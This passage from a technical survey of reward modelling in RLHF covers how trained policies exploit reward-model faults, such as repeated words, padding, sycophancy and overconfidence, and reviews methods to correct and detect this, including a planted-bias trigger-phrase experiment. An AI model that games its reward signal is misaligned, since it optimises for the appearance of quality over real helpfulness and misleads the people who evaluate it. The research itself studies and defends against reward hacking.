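$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where h_j is 1 if the response has fault j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A reply that scores 2.0 but has three faults gets 0.5, less than a plainer reply that scores 1.2 and has none. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses has that fault.

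Over training, the system accepted 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling policy trained without penalties ended with more than four of the listed faults per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

In both tasks, the policy trained with Dynalize scored higher at the end of training than the ordinarily trained policy did at its peak, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other language models found a similar or larger advantage when they rated the same counselling conversations, but no people rated the results.

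The penalties slowed the decline, but benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peaks. The method also reacts only after a fault has appeared. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty covered it.

### Retraining the reward model

A more direct remedy is to train the reward model not to reward the listed faults. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the chosen response had none of the faults and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected response had at least one fault.

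They then trained a policy against the new reward model. The reward model's score rose throughout, while the MindEval score again peaked and then declined. Most of the faults that emerged were different from the first set, so the policy had found other weaknesses in the reward model. The way the team chose the new pairs may have contributed, because the original reward model had scored every chosen response highly and the pairs could pass on any of its biases that weren't yet on the list.

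The team also trained the policy on whole conversations, in which it replied up to four times to a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, so the reward model might have penalised the repetition, but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

The original and retrained reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%, and nobody could have predicted from these figures that both policies would deteriorate. Other researchers have compared many reward models to test how well accuracy predicts a policy's quality.

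In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each one in turn as the true measure of quality and optimised policies against the other nine. A reward model's accuracy correlated with the policy's relative gain in quality (0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning), but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

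For reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs compare a top-ranked response with a middling one. This is probably because a well-trained policy writes mostly good responses, so the reward model has to tell the best from the merely decent. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts made accuracy a steadily worse predictor of reinforcement learning results, but weakened its predictions for best-of-n less.

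Malik and colleagues found a similar contrast when they validated RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, code and factual questions. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

In one experiment, 17 reward models were used to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised this average to around the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data. A very low benchmark score tended to predict a poor policy, but above that level a higher score made little difference.

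Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different base model than the policy, barely improved it, even though both base models belonged to the Llama 3.1 family. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. They report only the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show how far quality fell afterwards.

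A benchmark closer to the intended use doesn't necessarily predict a policy's quality much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. Its rank correlations with policy quality were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, although Ma, Gao and colleagues call it a faithful predictor. They compared just six reward models, so correlations that small could easily be chance.

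### Accurate but slow to teach

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters. If sixteen responses all score between 2.00 and 2.01, each score is within 0.01 of the average, so the policy hardly changes even if the order is perfect.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. As this variance falls, the training time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

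To test the idea, researchers treated the reward model ArmoRM's scores as true quality and made a perfectly accurate copy, which ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. They compared this copy with five ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. All the scores were on a common scale.

The squeezed copy had the lowest variance, and quality rose more slowly when the policy was trained against it than against less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because there were only six models and one was an artificial model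 with perfect accuracy.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the ordinary reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than when the team trained directly on ArmoRM, and sometimes it fell. The same reward model can also give widely spaced scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. When the team tried four public reward models on several policies, the best one depended on the policy, so no single ranking can be right for every policy.

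### Similar benchmark scores, opposite outcomes

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which makes it easier to see what accuracy doesn't measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind each correct verdict matched a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
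|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general chat, science, code and instruction following. The policy trained with RRM-32B saw its average on those tests collapse.

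One of the paper's examples suggests how this can happen. A user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A judge that prefers the first response because of its bullet points gives the right verdict, but a policy trained on its verdicts can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

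The comparison doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that shared lineage can matter a lot.

Lai and colleagues also trained two kinds of judge. One learned from verdicts alone, while the other, called R-Align, earned a reward only if its reasons matched the reference as well. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 59.4 with the first kind and to 61.7 with R-Align. Qwen3-14B without this training raised the average to 59.1, so the first kind was hardly better.

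Across the reward models tested, plain accuracy correlated with the policy's average at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs with both the right verdict and reasons that matched the reference explanations correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the one severe collapse could account for much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini.

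### Counting only the errors that do harm

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April, show that some errors make no difference to training and others even help. In the simplest version of their theory, the pressure to make a response more common is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ is the policy's average score. An overrated response does little harm if its score is still below average or if the policy almost never writes it.

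The formula also shows how an error in the reward model can help. Suppose an excellent response has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 20% and a reward of 0.8, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the pressure is 0.016 on the excellent response and 0.284 on the mediocre one. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response a score of −1, the policy would reach the excellent one sooner.

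Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small policy to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following just one could leave the policy following only the easy one. The policy could learn both faster if they rewarded it only for following both.

Harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 1.0, the chosen response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't because neither response scores high enough for training to favour it.

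The team trained four policies against each of 13 reward models and measured quality with ArmoRM. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to errors on responses that the policy was likely to write didn't reliably improve the predictions. Even an accuracy measure tailored to the policy was therefore a poor substitute for training the policy and testing it.

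## Correcting biases and checking that they are gone

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers can edit the finished model, change the comparisons it learns from, or restrict the information that reaches its scalar head. All three approaches have reduced measured bias, but few researchers have thoroughly checked whether a policy trained against the corrected scores gets better.

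### Subtracting a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state just before the scalar head reads it. To correct for length, they take verbose and concise correct solutions to the same GSM8K problems, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Rescaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. Null-space projection then removes the part of any hidden state that lies along p:

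$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The constant α sets the strength and is normally 1. Suppose hidden states have only two entries, p is (0.6, 0.8) and the scalar head w is (1, 0.5).

| Answer | Hidden state | Score | Part along p | Edited state | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.50 |
| Long, correct | (3.2, 2.6) | 4.5 | 4.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.50 |
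| Long, wrong | (2.4, 2.6) | 3.7 | 3.52 | (0.29, −0.22) | 0.18 |

Before the edit, the long wrong answer scores 1.2 points more than the short correct one. Afterwards, the two correct answers tie and the wrong one scores lowest. Replacing w with w − (w·p)p, which here is (0.4, −0.3), gives the same scores without changing the hidden states, so the correction adds no computation when the model is in use. However, the correction also removes anything useful along p.

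On the GSM8K test, the edit narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and padded solutions, whether a model had rewarded padding or penalised it. After a similar edit for hedging, every model preferred direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had got wrong. In three of the five models, a third edit made scores depend less on the position of the correct option.

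Projecting out a reward model's preference for confident statements can remove useful information. At full strength, the projection raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Qwen model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. That model's preference for confident statements evidently contained real information about which answers were right.

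The team couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing some other harm. They also considered the bias towards particular language models' styles hard to correct, because it can arise from many sources that vary with the prompt.

Applying the length, position and hedging corrections together reduced accuracy elsewhere only slightly, lowering the five models' average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3. The length edit also raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, and it raised the length-adjusted win rate on open-ended AlpacaEval prompts for four of the five models. The length direction used for AlpacaEval came from fresh AlpacaEval answers, though, so a developer may need a new direction for each kind of task.

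Sparse autoencoders allow narrower edits. Sun and colleagues found ten features that responded to Markdown and set them to zero during scoring, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train a similar network so that chosen features stand for length, confidence, sycophancy and other attributes, then adjust the scalar head to depend less on them. Their method chooses the edits for a new dataset from the responses and their scores, without preference labels. It raised average Hard accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, while further training with a method based on robust reward model training reached 56.8%.

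### Reweighting the training pairs

A developer can retrain the model on the same comparisons, weighted differently, instead of editing the finished model. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues estimate how each comparison affects a bias and set that comparison's weight accordingly.

They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs in the ordinary way. They then took noisy training steps around the finished model to produce many slightly different versions that still fitted the data well. For each version they recorded the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. If versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to have a low Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The estimate of this effect, the pair's susceptibility, is

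$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_j-L\big)$$

where φ is the loss on one group of benchmark comparisons, ℓ_j the loss on training pair j, and L the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower φ.

Each pair therefore has three susceptibilities. The team chose a target for the three benchmark losses, dμ = (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss and lowering the Normal and Hard losses. The weight of pair j is

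$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,\chi_j^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}d\mu$$

Here χ_j holds the pair's three susceptibilities, χ holds those of all the pairs, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. A pair gains weight if its effects line up with the target and loses weight if they oppose it. The matrix in the middle corrects for correlations between the three losses. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

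Retraining with these weights raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%, averaged over five runs, so the new model relies much less on style. But it isn't better at recognising a correct answer. On Normal comparisons, where style doesn't help identify the correct answer, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Overall RM-Bench accuracy hardly changed, and the RewardBench 2 score fell from 77.4 to 76.0.

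Results also varied widely between subjects. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points in chat and by 0.3 in code. On harmless requests that sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had treated these as examples of a preference for length and cut their average weight to 0.27, so the model lost much of what it had learned about unnecessary refusals. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop in Easy accuracy from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain in Hard accuracy. Because every weight belongs to a readable pair, developers can trace side effects to specific training examples, which they can't do with an edit to the hidden states.

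A finer target with separate losses for five subject areas avoided the collapse. It raised the model's Hard accuracy by 10.2 points but lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Simple reweighting by length did far worse than either target; it overcorrected so much that Hard accuracy exceeded Easy accuracy.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, so one estimate can be reused across a model family. The gain in Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points. The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

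### Narrowing what the scalar head can use

Both of these methods need an example of the bias or a benchmark that measures it. An information bottleneck needs neither. In InfoRM, which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe in its fullest version, the network turns each hidden state into a short, noisy code and computes the score from that. The network sets a mean and a variance for every entry of the code, and the entry's value is a random draw from that bell curve. Training minimises

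$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)+\lambda\sum_{y}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where q is the distribution of the code s, the sum covers the two responses, and the last symbol is a standard bell curve in every entry. An entry with mean m and variance v costs ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). If m is 0 and v is 1 whatever the text, the entry carries no information and costs nothing. If a response gives it a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, it costs 2.3. The network therefore keeps only information that improves its predictions enough to pay for itself.

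The reward model may well keep using length. If longer responses win 65% of the training pairs, length helps to predict the label and takes up only one entry. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, pointing out that the objective doesn't refer to the unwanted attributes.

Results for InfoRM are mixed. Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models and had GPT-4 compare the responses. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, the InfoRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and no penalty for drifting from its starting point. Against a policy trained with that penalty, InfoRM still won clearly on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it was slightly ahead with two of the language models and behind with the other two. InfoRM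 did worse in other teams' tests. Li and colleagues found no average gain across nine benchmarks with either of two starting policies.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, saw a mathematics policy trained against InfoRM fall from 66.9% to 48.0%, far below where it started. Their own method, CausalRM, splits the hidden state into two codes. The "causal" code feeds the scalar head, and the "non-causal" code is meant to absorb things like length and flattery. Training combines several goals:

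- The causal code has to predict preferences, with the same kind of bottleneck as InfoRM.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original hidden state from the two codes together, so the network can't simply discard information.
- A second scoring head tries to predict preferences from the non-causal code. The training algorithm reverses its gradient before passing it back, so the rest of the network learns to make that prediction impossible.

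The loss can't guarantee that the causal code excludes non-causal features such as length. Length predicts preference in most datasets, so if the non-causal code contains length information, the second head can use it, and the reversed gradient pushes it out. The decoder still needs that information, so it will probably move to the causal code.

CausalRM nevertheless lost little accuracy when the team planted a bias in the training data. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it at random at test time. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data. InfoRM lost 4.0 points and CausalRM lost 1.7, so compression seems to discourage this kind of shortcut even though the phrase predicted the training labels.

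The trained policies also improved. With CausalRM, the mathematics policy reached 74.0% on the benchmarks it had trained for and 89.6% on five others, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM gave short and long solutions almost the same average score, but those solutions also differed in other ways.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

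Even a correction that works as intended can have side effects in the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a penalty for every token. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
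| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

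Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Unwanted features overlap, so when one no longer raises the reward, training can shift to another. Here, hedges add length and reward models already score them lower, so dropping them raises the reward in two ways. The experiment is stronger evidence for the side effect than for this explanation, since shorter responses may also have left out facts or reasoning that would have led to the right answer.

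Baldo and colleagues had a similar result. After they retrained their counselling reward model to stop rewarding a list of faults, the next policy developed mostly different faults.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected scores with one trained on the originals.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
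|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column includes any change, even an improvement. For example, a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would be classed as contaminated under this scheme.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

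They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Response | True quality | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
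| Padded | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Confident but wrong | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With β = 1, full training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e raised to its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A policy that starts by writing good and padded responses equally often, and never confident wrong ones, reaches an average quality of 0.56 with the original scores and 0.87 with the corrected ones. For a policy that starts with a third of each, the correction lowers average quality from 0.42 to 0.29, because confident wrong responses rise from 24% to 67% of its output.

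The reward model, the correction and the true qualities are the same in both cases. Any fixed test built from these responses gives the same result for both, so it can't distinguish the success from the harmful substitution.

The theorem assumes that the test set does not change with the starting policy and that training reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The proof constructs its four policies in a simplified setting with bell curves and linear scores. It shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. A developer also usually knows which policy they will train. If the test set were a large sample of that policy's responses with known quality, they could in principle estimate the outcome by reweighting the sample, as in the example. But a response can be so rare at the start that no sample includes it, and training can still make it common.

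Tests that use only the order of the scores, such as pair accuracy, also miss changes in their scale. Corrections often change the scale, and this alone can alter the resulting policy, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the policy as well. They propose using the original and corrected reward models in a short reinforcement-learning run or in best-of-n, then comparing the results on true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also suggest repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families and reporting how much the correction changed the scale of the scores. They prove that these measurements can distinguish the outcomes if the tester can measure true quality and has listed all the unwanted features. Because the measurements are averages, they would miss a change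 that made some responses much more confident and others much less.

### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to certify success by this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the team retested the methods. Twelve others showed that the trained policy had improved but didn't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality at all. No work in the review measured the trained policy's confidence, which was the feature that went wrong in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment.

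A length correction can work on average across prompts but fail among responses to the same prompt. One earlier method estimates the average relationship between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. In a retest on AlpacaEval, this cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. Among those, all four newer reward models preferred shorter responses after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

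The other retest was of null-space projection, a method from the same two lead authors. The method improved true quality for four of the five reward models and lowered it for one.

The review doesn't show that these corrections fail. Its standard is strict, and a method can work even if its developers didn't measure everything needed to prove it.

### Corrections that improved a trained policy

The strongest evidence that corrections can work comes from studies that trained policies and measured more than the targeted bias. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with reinforcement learning, one against a Mistral 7B reward model and the other against the same model after they had edited its scalar head. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses for quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

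| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Policies from two model families produced shorter, less sycophantic responses with no loss of rated quality. This evaluation comes close to the recommended check but leaves out confidence and factual accuracy, both of which got worse under the length penalty.

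Li and colleagues tested factual accuracy. They train a small classifier to tell from the reward model's hidden states which of two responses is longer, and train the reward model to prevent the classifier from succeeding. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the resulting reward model averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% before training and 63.3% when trained with an ordinary Skywork reward model. It scored 55.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 49.0% with the Skywork model, and its responses on another test were shorter than the baseline's. So shortening a policy's answers doesn't have to reduce their factual accuracy.

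In the same experiments, a flat penalty per token lowered the average to 61.4% for this policy but raised it slightly for another. The penalty is the same for useful tokens as for padding, which may be why it is riskier than removing the preference for length from the reward model.

Testing the reward model alone would have understated the benefit of this method, because the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 with ordinary training to 0.47 with this method.

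### Faults that nobody listed

Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy wouldn't have caught a policy that put "galactic" into every story. One way to address this is to have a language model add penalties as faults emerge during training. Another is to use InfoRM's latent code, which lets a developer look for unusual responses without naming a fault.

Miao and colleagues computed the codes of responses from the starting policy, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far each response from the trained policy lay from them:

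$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

With a single entry, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the starting policy's responses average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a response at 3 has a distance of 4. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than the rest. The team flags a response if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should be that far from the mean, and treats a rising share of flagged responses as a signal to stop training.

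They also used the distance as a penalty, replacing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With Llama 2 7B, this beat InfoRM with the usual penalty by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts, with the rest tied, but only by 30% to 24% on harmlessness prompts.

Using this distance to detect reward hacking has limits. It requires training an InfoRM model, because the team didn't find the same pattern in an ordinary reward model's hidden states. The team used GPT-4 to look for common kinds of reward hacking, so it is unclear how well the distance detects new kinds. A response can also be unusual because it is better than anything the starting policy wrote, and a developer can't tell from the distance alone whether a response is better or is reward hacking.
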